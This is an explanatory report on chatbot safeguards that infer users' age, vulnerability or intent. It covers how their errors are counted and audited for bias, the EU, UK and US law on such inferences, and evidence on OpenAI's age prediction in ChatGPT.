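# AI safeguards that infer a user's age, intent or vulnerability

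## What safeguards infer about users, and how errors are counted

Companies that offer AI chatbots and similar services use safeguards such as monitors, filters, restrictions and alerts to reduce harm. Some safeguards treat all users alike, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent. Others depend on a fact about the user that the provider can rarely observe, such as whether the user is a child, is close to self-harm or plans to hurt someone. Software estimates such facts from what people write, from when and how they use the service, or from a voice or a face. An attribute estimated this way is called an inferred attribute. The estimates are sometimes wrong, and they may be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

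OpenAI can move an adult's account on its chatbot, ChatGPT, to ChatGPT for Teens after months of use, even if the adult gave a true date of birth when signing up. The teen version has tighter limits on gore, sexual or violent roleplay and some other material. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company predicts age from signals such as the topics people discuss and the hours at which they use the service, and a new prediction can override the birth date on file. The adult is told of the change by email and can return to the adult version by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages.

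PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, collected complaints from adults whose accounts OpenAI had marked as underage. One subscriber replied to OpenAI's email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and OpenAI corrected the age by hand without asking for a document. Complaints like these show that the error happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many adults the system did not flag or how many of the flagged accounts did belong to teenagers.

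### Age, vulnerability and intent

Age is the easiest of these attributes to check because a passport or birth certificate can establish whether someone is 18, and the answer changes only once, on a predictable date. A provider that has seen good proof can stop guessing, and OpenAI says it stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. However, some people have no such document, and others will not show one to a chatbot company.

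Even a correct age is only a rough guide to what the provider wants to know. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) justifies the teenage restrictions by differences in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation. These vary a good deal among people of the same age, and none changes abruptly at eighteen. A safeguard can therefore get someone's age right and still restrict a steady seventeen-year-old but not an impulsive nineteen-year-old. Better age prediction would not fix this, because the problem results from the rule itself.

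No document can confirm that a person is vulnerable. Vulnerability includes several conditions, such as acute distress and a risk of suicide or self-harm, and a person can enter or leave any of them within a day. OpenAI's parental controls can notify a parent when the system detects signs of acute distress in a teenager's use of ChatGPT. Whether such an alert was right depends on the period chosen, since the same teenager may be at risk at some point in the year but not on the night of the alert. A clinician who interviews the teenager the next morning makes a better judgement than the software did, but the clinician can also be wrong, and is assessing the teenager's state that morning rather than the night before.

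The alert may also change the outcome. If a parent reads the notification and stays up with the teenager, and no harm occurs that night, the case looks the same in the records as a false alarm.

Intent, meaning what the user plans to do with an answer, is harder still. A nurse, a crime novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner could all ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is fatal. Any of them could give a reason, and the poisoner could lie. Some people who ask have not decided what they will do, so there is no settled intent to detect. A confession, an arrest or a later message that spells out the plan occasionally reveals harmful intent, but innocent intent is hardly ever confirmed because no one records which questions led to nothing. Refusing to answer also removes one way of finding out what the person would have done.

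The same question about painkillers might come from someone planning to poison another person, someone who means to take the tablets themselves, or a fifteen-year-old doing homework. A single message can therefore bear on intent, vulnerability and age at once, and these call for different responses. The poisoner should get a refusal and the person in crisis should get help, while the fifteen-year-old may need only a more careful answer. A provider that treats them all as "risky users" will respond wrongly to some of them, even when it was right to notice the message.

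### Inferring to act and inferring to audit

The safeguards described so far make inferences about users only to decide how to treat them. Bias testing uses another kind of inference, which is easy to confuse with the first because the techniques look very similar.

Suppose an auditor at the provider, a regulator or a university wants to know whether the age safeguard puts Black adults into the teenage version more often than it puts white adults there. The auditor needs to know users' race, which chatbot providers rarely record, but can estimate it from other data the provider holds, perhaps surnames and postal addresses. The estimate is an imputed label, meaning a group membership, or a probability of membership, that a proxy method assigns to a person for use in an audit.

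A safeguard infers an attribute to decide how to treat a particular user, whereas an auditor infers group membership to test whether the safeguard treats groups alike. The same attribute can serve either purpose. For example, a safeguard may use an estimated age to switch on teenage restrictions, and an auditor may use the same estimate to test whether a crisis detector misses more teenagers than adults.

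Mistakes in the two roles do different damage. When the safeguard errs, a person bears the cost, as an adult in the teenage version or as someone in crisis whom nobody noticed. When the auditor puts a white user in the Black group, nothing happens to that user's account. But enough such mistakes will distort the comparison, and the audit may then miss a real disparity or report one that does not exist. An auditor can live with a good deal of uncertainty about each individual if the errors leave the group averages close to right. (Whether they do is a separate question, and often the answer is no.)

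The separation also needs protecting because once a file of imputed ethnicities exists, someone could feed it into the safeguard. The file is sensitive even if nobody acts on it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule in US lending, where regulators use imputed classes to assess decisions but lenders may not use them to make decisions.

Much of this practice comes from lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status, but Congress soon extended it to race, national origin and other grounds. Since 1976, Regulation B, which implements the Act, has generally barred lenders from asking about or recording an applicant's race. *Amendments to Regulation B (Equal Credit Opportunity)* (Smith, Hurt and colleagues, 2003), a staff memo to the governors of the Federal Reserve, gives the reasoning that lenders who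 do not have the information are less likely to use it unlawfully. The main exception was home loans, where concern about discrimination was specific enough that the regulation required lenders to record race so that agencies could check for it. Card issuers and car lenders had no such records, but they also had to avoid racial discrimination. For decades, this included unintentional discrimination. Under the regulation's "effects test", which the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces to 1977, a practice that was neutral on its face could still break the law if it harmed one group more than others.

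The Federal Reserve proposed in 1999 to let lenders collect the data voluntarily. Most of the federal financial regulators and the Justice Department supported the proposal because records of race would make discrimination easier to find. Most lenders objected, fearing that unreliable data would lead to lawsuits and that collection would later become mandatory. Smith and colleagues recommended keeping the ban, with a narrow exception for lenders that test their own compliance. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a bank examiners' manual last updated in December 2024, still sets out both the ban and the exception. Regulators who wanted to check car loans therefore had to estimate race, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did so from surnames and addresses, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Regulators also expected lenders to examine their own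 lending with proxy data, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site. The legal pressure has since eased because a CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026 removed the effects test, though Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau still looks for intentional discrimination.

### One hundred users

Both kinds of inference start from a proxy, which is observed data that stands in for the attribute, such as the hours of use for age or a surname for ethnicity. In a typical safeguard, a model combines many proxies into a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the user is more likely to be a minor. The provider picks a threshold, and the safeguard flags every user who scores above it. A flag means that the safeguard has classified the user as a minor (or as at risk or malicious, depending on the safeguard). Counting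 errors requires the ground truth, which is the attribute's actual value.

In this invented example, a small service has 100 users. The service hasn't seen their passports, but a researcher has and can compare each user's age with the service's flags.

| | Flagged as a minor | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minors** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Adults** | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| **Total** | 17 | 83 | 100 |

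A table of this kind is a confusion matrix, which shows how many people in each true category the system assigned to each category. Here "positive" means flagged as a minor, so the 9 flagged adults are false positives and the 2 minors passed as adults are false negatives. Some age studies reverse the terms and call a minor who passes as an adult a false positive, so the definitions need checking before figures are compared.

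Suppose 10 of 100 users are minors, and a safeguard flags 8 of the minors and 9 of the 90 adults. The base rate is the share of all users who have the attribute, here 10%. The false positive rate is the share of adults who are flagged, also 10% (9 of 90). The false negative rate is the share of minors who are missed, 20% (2 of 10). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are minors, about 47% (8 of 17).

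These figures differ because they divide by different groups of people, and many arguments about safeguards arise because people have different groups in mind. The provider can truthfully say that the safeguard flags only one adult in ten, while a critic can truthfully say that most of the people in the teenage version are adults. Both are describing the same 9 users, the provider as a share of the 90 adults and the critic as a share of the 17 flagged users. The gap between these shares widens as the attribute gets rarer, because there are then fewer true cases relative to false alarms.

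Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A safeguard that flagged nobody would protect no one but still classify 90 of the 100 users correctly, compared with 89 for this safeguard.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the provider lowers it, the safeguard might catch 9 of the 10 minors but flag 18 adults. If the provider raises it, the safeguard might flag only 2 adults but catch only 5 minors. Only a better score, from better proxies or a better model, reduces both errors together. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age, which amounts to accepting more false positives in order to have fewer false negatives. That choice is part of the reason the adult in the opening case was flagged.

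For a bias audit, the researcher has to split the table by group. Suppose 60 of the 90 adults are in group A and 30 are in group B, and the 9 wrongly flagged adults include 3 from A and 6 from B. The false positive rate is then 5% in group A (3 of 60) and 20% in group B (6 of 30). This gap of 15 percentage points is not visible in the overall rate of 10%. With only 9 errors, the gap could be due to chance, so a real audit would need far more users.

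The calculation required the true age of all 100 users, to identify the adults, and the group membership of each of the 90 adults, including the 81 whom the safeguard treated correctly. An auditor without records of group membership has to impute the labels, and these have their own confusion matrix, with true groups in the rows and assigned groups in the columns. If the method places some of the 6 flagged adults from group B in group A, the measured gap changes even though the safeguard has not.

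Outside the example, the truth is known only for people whom someone has verified, asked or followed up, and they are not a random sample. Flagged adults who send in a selfie are counted as false positives, but others would rather leave. One user quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* threatened to cancel the subscription and delete the account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. An adult who does that, or who never appeals, stays in the provider's records as a suspected minor. A minor who passes as an adult has good reason to keep quiet. A provider that counts its errors from appeals will therefore find some of the 9 false positives and almost none of the 2 false negatives. Errors about vulnerability and intent are even harder to count, because it is often unclear which row of the table a person belongs in.

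## Checking whether the law permits the inference

Before building a safeguard that infers something about its users, a provider has to find out whether the law requires, permits or forbids the inference. If the inference is lawful in principle, the provider still needs a legal basis for processing the data behind it, and must give users the rights that come with that basis. The answers differ by country, attribute and purpose. Separate rules, such as Article 4a of the EU's AI Act and US lending and insurance law, govern inference for bias audits.

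### Required, permitted or forbidden

Legislators have written far more duties about age than about vulnerability or intent. In the EU, the main duties about age are in Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online platforms. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), platforms open to minors must take appropriate and proportionate measures for minors' privacy, safety and security, and they must not show adverts based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Neither obligation requires platforms to estimate anyone's age. Under Article 28(3), platforms need not process extra personal data to work out whether a user is a minor.

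A chatbot may not count as an online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, which reserves that term for services that store information and spread it to the public at a user's request. A feed of user-made chatbot characters fits that definition better than a private conversation does. Most small firms are exempt from the duty even if they run online platforms. The European Audiovisual Observatory defines small firms as those with fewer than 50 people and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

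The European Commission explained what it expects in guidelines on the protection of minors, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The guidelines do not bind anyone, but the Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and uses them to judge compliance. They cover all age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, and match the method to the risk:

- Verification by document or trusted digital identity suits high risks, such as gambling and pornography, and any service whose own terms set a minimum age of 18.
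- Estimation suits medium risks and services with a lower minimum age, if an independent third party supplies the method or independent auditors have checked it.
- Self-declaration, where users simply state their age, is not good enough for either.

OpenAI estimates users' ages itself, so a platform using a similar method under Article 28 would need the independent audit. The Commission also expects platforms to publish their false positive and false negative rates. Its example of poor practice is an invented social network that admits users from the age of 13 and relies on its own model, which has a margin of error of two years either way. The model would admit many eleven- and twelve-year-olds and reject many teenagers old enough to join. The Commission doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so designers can tell from the example only that a two-year margin is too wide.

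The EU may adopt stricter rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms, and would also address risky AI systems. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that children under 13 could have no account, and those between 13 and 15 could have only a "mini account" inside a parent's, with an hour a day of screen time. Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

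The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 goes further than EU law by requiring services that allow pornography, or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from that content. The duty has applied to services that publish their own pornography since January 2025 and to services where users share content since July 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, judges whether a method is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but sets no numerical pass mark. Fairness means avoiding or minimising bias and discriminatory outcomes, so a method that works well on average but badly for darker-skinned users could fail. Ofcom's list of methods that could qualify includes facial age estimation, photo ID checks and estimates based on where someone has used an email address, but not predictions from what people write to a chatbot.

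The Children's Code from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is more flexible. A service can establish age with a certainty that suits the risk, or it can give every user the protections meant for children, which requires no inference. As passed in 2023, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it works as a search service, lets users share content or produces pornography. Ministers announced in February 2026 that they would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. The UK has also announced a social media ban for under-16s, which LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* cites as a precedent for the Commission's proposal.

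In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers only children under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to general services with "actual knowledge" that a particular user is a child. A general service has no duty to investigate users' ages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the COPPA rule in 2025, with most changes binding from April 2026. It kept the actual knowledge standard but added biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints and face templates, to the data that need parental consent. No court has settled whether a model's score, such as an 80% probability that a user is eleven, amounts to actual knowledge. A careful provider would not assume that it does not, especially if the provider already acts on the same score for other purposes.

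Two newer California laws treat knowledge of age differently. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. An operator who knows that a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. The law will treat an app developer who receives the bracket as knowing the user's age range, and the developer may override it only on clear and convincing information. A guess based on behaviour would have to be very good to meet that standard.

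Other states are drafting their own rules. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August. Ambrose, writing for a technology think tank, opposes age checks for all users and proposes an opt-in "child flag" that a parent sets once on the device. The flag would spare adults from proving their age, but it would miss every child whose parent did not set it.

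The First Amendment limits when US legislatures can require age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see such material, but the majority treated the burden of proving one's age as incidental to a lawful aim and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than speech restrictions usually face. A law requiring age checks for chatbots would be harder to defend, because minors have no right to the material covered by the Texas law but can lawfully read most of what a chatbot writes. Lower courts have divided over laws that require age checks for social media. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an adult cannot use it to challenge a company that chooses to estimate ages.

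Some laws on vulnerability require a provider to notice distress. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or self-harm. California's SB 243 requires a similar protocol for users of every age. An operator could try to meet either law by reacting only to explicit statements, without scoring each user's state of mind, but it would then miss people who only hint at their distress.

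The EU's AI Act instead bans some uses of these inferences. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A provider could lawfully use a loneliness score to have a chatbot suggest a helpline, but using the same score to time an offer of a costly subscription could be unlawful. A designer who builds the score for helpline suggestions should therefore keep it from the team that times subscription offers.

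Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that the ban applies only to inference from biometric data, and that the Act's preamble bases it partly on the scientific weakness of such inference. The ban therefore doesn't cover a school chatbot that detects distress from a pupil's typed words, but it does cover one that detects it from the pupil's voice, unless the school can show a medical or safety reason. The Commission reads that exception narrowly and does not accept general stress monitoring under it. Both bans have applied since February 2025. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes to the Act that kept its main provisions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).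 The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

For intent, most laws require a provider to act on what it already knows, but not to search. Article 8 of the DSA rules out a general duty to monitor users, but Article 18 requires hosting services to notify the authorities if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. US federal law is similar for child sexual abuse material and, since 2024, for the enticement of children. The UK comes closest to requiring an inference about intent. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a service judging whether content is illegal must consider whether there are reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental element.

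Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A detector that assesses a user's request for poison uses evidence beyond a profile. Raising the user's risk score for being young, male and online at 3 a.m. would be much closer to what the article prohibits.

### The legal basis

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a guess about an identifiable person is personal data, even if it is wrong. The provider needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 to process it. For age inference, the realistic options are legal obligation and legitimate interests. The first applies where a law, such as the Digital Services Act (DSA) or a national statute, requires the check. The second requires the provider to weigh its purpose against the user's rights and give particular weight to children's rights. Consent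 works badly because the provider would need to know the user's age to tell whether the user can consent alone.

Special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity, beliefs or sexuality, need a further justification under Article 9. The EU's Court of Justice has decided in a series of cases that data can fall into these categories because of what can be inferred from them. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but the Court held that Article 9 applied because readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from the partner's name, as Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains.

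The Court went further in a 2023 case about Meta, which had collected data on visits to websites on subjects such as health and religion. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, data count as sensitive whatever the company intended, and even if what they reveal about the person is wrong. The Court's Grand Chamber decided *Lindenapotheke*, a dispute about a pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, on 4 October 2024, according to *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*. Customers had entered a name, an address and an order. In a passage quoted by Härting, another law firm, the Court held that for data to count as sensitive, it is enough that someone's state of health can be inferred from them by combination or deduction. It did not matter that some customers were buying for somebody else.

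Under these rulings, a suicide-risk score is almost certainly health data, even if it is only a probability and most flagged users turn out to be safe. Age is not special category data, but the data used to estimate it may be. OpenAI's age prediction uses the topics people discuss, and a log of topics can reveal an illness, a religion or a sexual orientation, even if the company only wanted to know whether the user was at least 18. A provider can reduce this problem by using less revealing proxies or by discarding the topics once the model has produced a score, though it still needs a justification for processing them in the first place. A selfie becomes special category data when software processes it to identify someone uniquely, such as by matching it with a passport. Estimating age from a face need not involve such identification.

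Article 9 has few exceptions that suit a crisis detector. Explicit consent is possible, but the people most in need of help may not have given it. The exception for vital interests covers only people who are physically or legally unable to consent. The remaining exception, for substantial public interest, requires a specific EU or national law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 permits processing to safeguard children and adults at risk where the provider cannot reasonably obtain consent or where asking for it would defeat the purpose. In EU countries without an equivalent law, a provider that runs a crisis detector on all users has a weak legal case.

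A guess about malicious intent, right or wrong, may also fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which allows only official authorities to process data about criminal convictions and offences unless the law authorises others to do so. It is unclear whether "this user may be planning a poisoning" is data about an offence when no offence has happened. A flag for extremism also reveals political or religious beliefs.

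The EU may amend parts of these rules. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, so the present text still applies. According to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White), the member states kept the existing definition of personal data and proposed safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification.

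Neither exception would help a crisis detector much. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) limits the AI exception to sensitive data that remain in a system incidentally, despite efforts to keep them out. It excludes data that users give the system once it is running, and sensitive data that are necessary for the system's purpose. Both exclusions apply to a crisis detector, because it needs to find signs of distress in users' messages. The biometric exception is for confirming a claimed identity by one-to-one comparison, which is a different task from estimating an age from a face.

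The United States has no general requirement to find a legal basis, so a provider may infer most things unless a specific law prevents it. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires notice and a written release before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a deliberate one. The Act may not cover age estimation, because a federal appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) that face data that cannot identify anyone are not biometric identifiers. A vendor could rely on that ruling if it deletes the image and keeps only an age, but not if it keeps a reusable face template. Washington's My Health My Data Act is closer to the European approach, because its definition of health data expressly includes information that algorithms infer from non-health data.

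### What the user can demand

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can still obtain human review, give their side and contest the outcome. Such a decision may use special category data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

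Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether the effect is significant. Losing access to violent roleplay for a day probably is not significant, but losing an account used for work or being reported to the police much more plausibly is. An alert to a parent about a teenager's suicide risk could be significant too, but Article 22 would not apply if a person reviewed each case before sending the alert and could change the result. If the reviewer approves every alert in a few seconds, the decision is still automated in substance.

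Many providers buy inferences from outside companies, and the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 determines who is responsible. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave banks a score for each applicant and argued that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells a "probability of being a minor" could be making an Article 22 decision if the platform blocks everyone above a threshold. In a 2025 case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, and that a mathematical formula is not enough.

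The pending amendments would alter Article 22 less than the Commission wanted. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed the Council's removal of proposed changes to the article's structure. The June draft still included a clarification that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help a provider who argues that checking ages by hand is possible but impractical.

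The UK has already loosened its version of the rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed a provider to make significant automated decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use special category data, which would include most decisions based on a crisis score.

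Users in the EU and UK can also have inaccurate data corrected. This works well for a user's age but badly for a model's score. If a model gives a 35-year-old a 70% probability of being a minor, the provider can reply that the score accurately records the model's output. Mukundan and colleagues point out that data protection law requires records to be accurate, but an accurate record can still support an unwarranted conclusion. The user can at least insist that the provider label the score as an estimate and stop treating them as a minor.

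### When a wrong inference is discrimination

In many legal systems, a provider can unlawfully discriminate against a user it wrongly believes is disabled, because the courts ask why the provider treated the user worse, and a mistaken belief can be the reason. Otherwise victims would have to prove that they were disabled, and providers with less accurate data would be less likely to be held liable.

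In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), a police officer with mild hearing loss applied for a transfer. Her hearing loss did not amount to a disability, but a senior officer refused the transfer because she thought the applicant's hearing would get worse and leave the force with an officer on restricted duties. The Court of Appeal in England upheld a finding of disability discrimination. The senior officer had predicted from a proxy, much as a safeguard does. US disability law similarly protects people whom others merely regard as having an impairment.

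The Court of Justice's *CHEZ* judgment (2015) is closer still to the inference of intent, because it concerned a company that inferred bad intent from an address. The Bulgarian electricity company believed that residents of a mostly Roma district tampered with their meters, so it hung the district's meters about six metres up instead of the usual 1.7. A local shopkeeper who was neither Roma nor a suspect complained that she could not read hers. The Court held that EU race equality law protected her as well, because she suffered from a measure aimed at an ethnic group.

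In the UK, an adult whom a chatbot treats as a child could argue direct age discrimination, since the Equality Act protects adults who use services. But unlike direct race discrimination, direct age discrimination is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and protecting children is clearly a legitimate aim. The adult's best argument would be that the provider made the mistake too often or made it too hard to correct. Malicious intent is not a protected characteristic, so wrongly accusing a user of it is discrimination only if the accusation is connected with a characteristic that is protected, for example because the model treats Arabic phrases as a sign of extremism.

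A safeguard can also discriminate without inferring any protected characteristic, if its errors fall more heavily on one group. The age safeguard in the invented service wrongly flagged adults in group B four times as often as adults in group A. If those groups were ethnic groups and the difference held up in a larger sample, UK and EU law on indirect discrimination would require the provider to justify the practice as proportionate. Saving money by using a cheaper model would be a weak justification. US law offers less protection because no general federal statute bans unintended disparities in consumer services. In 2023, the FTC instead accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfair practices. Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly matched customers to images of suspected shoplifters, more often in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities, and staff had followed people or called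 the police on them. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for security for five years.

### Where duties conflict

A provider can comply with one law in a way that breaches another. In the EU, Article 28 of the DSA calls for a high level of safety for minors, which gives platforms a reason to find out which users are minors. But the GDPR requires platforms to collect no more data than necessary. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, noted in its comments on the draft guidelines (EDPB (2025)) that the DSA applies without prejudice to the GDPR. Platforms must therefore still comply with the GDPR when protecting minors, and under Article 28(3) they cannot argue that the DSA forced them to collect more data.

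A rough estimate of a user's age can intrude on privacy more than firm proof does. The Commission's guidelines warn that less accurate methods may process more personal data than accurate ones. An age predictor may analyse months of conversations to produce an uncertain answer, whereas a well-designed digital token reveals only that its holder is over 18. The guidelines favour "double-blind" checks, in which the platform does not learn who the user is and the verifier does not learn which platform requested the check. If such tokens become common, a provider will find it harder to show that analysing everyone's conversations is necessary.

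In the United States, COPPA's duties for general-audience services begin with actual knowledge that a user is a child, so a provider that looks for children acquires obligations it could have avoided by not looking. Checking also used to create a legal risk, because collecting a child's data to determine their age could require parental consent before the provider knew the user was a child. In February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not enforce the consent requirement in this situation if the service uses the data only to determine age, deletes them promptly and takes reasonable steps to choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate. This is an enforcement policy that a later commission could withdraw, and it does not bind the states.

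New York requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation, but under the GDPR the resulting inference is health data, which the provider may need explicit consent to process. A company serving both markets could respond to distress within the conversation and keep no lasting risk score for European users. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the GDPR also covers data that exist for only a few seconds. The company would also lose the ability to notice when a European user's condition worsens over several weeks.

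Deleting data also conflicts with accountability. The Commission wants platforms that verify age to keep nothing beyond the age group, and the FTC wants prompt deletion, but a user who contests a decision needs an explanation from the provider. The provider would satisfy most of both demands by keeping the score, date, model version and outcome, but not the selfie or the conversations.

| Attribute | Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 |
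|---|---|---|
| **Age** | EU | Allowed, and expected for riskier platforms under DSA Article 28. The GDPR limits the data. The KIDS Act is only a proposal. |
| **Age** | UK | Required for services that allow pornography or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, by a "highly effective" method. Otherwise allowed. |
| **Age** | US | Allowed, and required by some state laws, such as those on pornography sites. COPPA imposes no duty to investigate. Biometric laws restrict some methods. |
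| **Vulnerability** | EU | Restricted as health data. The AI Act bans harmful exploitation, and bans biometric emotion inference at work and in education with narrow exceptions. |
| **Vulnerability** | UK | Restricted as health data, but allowed for safeguarding under conditions. |
| **Vulnerability** | US | Protocols for suicidal users required for companion chatbots in New York and California. Restricted in Washington State as health data. |
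| **Intent** | EU | Allowed within limits. No general duty to monitor. The AI Act bans crime prediction based solely on profiling. |
| **Intent** | UK | Required in part, when a regulated service judges whether content is illegal. |
| **Intent** | US | Generally allowed. Providers must report known child sexual abuse material and enticement but need not search for them. |

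## Inferring age

A provider that may lawfully infer age can estimate it from how an account is used, what the user writes, or the user's voice or face. The evidence on these methods is uneven. A US government laboratory has tested facial age estimation for years, whereas the best-known error rate for estimates based on account behaviour comes from a newspaper report.

### Account behaviour

OpenAI announced its system in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. It began rolling the system out on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The model uses topics, hours of use, how long the account has existed, how its use changes over time and the user's stated age. Each signal is weak alone. Someone who doesn't use ChatGPT during school hours and asks about algebra in the evening could be a pupil, a teacher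 or a parent helping with homework. OpenAI also says that running the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, so the mix of signals may well have changed since January.

OpenAI defaults to the teen version when it is unsure of a user's age or has incomplete information about the account. A new prediction can move an unverified account into or out of the teen version.

According to OpenAI, Persona's requirements for an adult who contests a flag vary by country, and in some places they can include both a live selfie and a document. If the user sends a document, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photo on it. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Adults who would rather send nothing can keep using the teen version. Adults can't always verify their age before being flagged, because OpenAI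 doesn't offer verification to every account.

OpenAI doesn't give an error rate on its pages about the system. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. This false negative rate came up because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, since postponed, and each missed minor would have had access to it. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* that the system had this rate "at one point", so the figure may describe an older version of the model.

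The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the number of under-18s who use ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. Missing 12% of them would mean missing 12 million, but the true number is probably lower, because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up go into the teen version without any prediction. The 12% figure also came without a false positive rate. A system that flagged every user would miss no minors, so this figure alone makes it hard to tell whether the model is any good.

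A later outside test suggests that the system does much worse with minors who have just opened an account with a false birth date. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

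If the system had an independent 12% chance of missing each such account, it would miss three in a row about once in 580 attempts, so the 12% figure probably doesn't apply to accounts like these. We can't get a better figure from the test, though, because adults in the San Francisco Bay Area wrote all the prompts, and a real child's account might look different after a few months. Fowler (2026), arguing the institute's side in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, says that seven days is already a long time for a child to spend in the adult version.

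The result also seems inconsistent with the stated default. A week-old account with many middle-school topics looks like a case of incomplete information, which should lead to the teen version. The model may have been wrongly confident, or the stated age of 19 may have outweighed everything else. Either way, one part of the product was writing replies suited to a 13-year-old while another part treated the account as an adult's. That is awkward for a provider in places where its legal duties depend on whether it knows a user is a minor.

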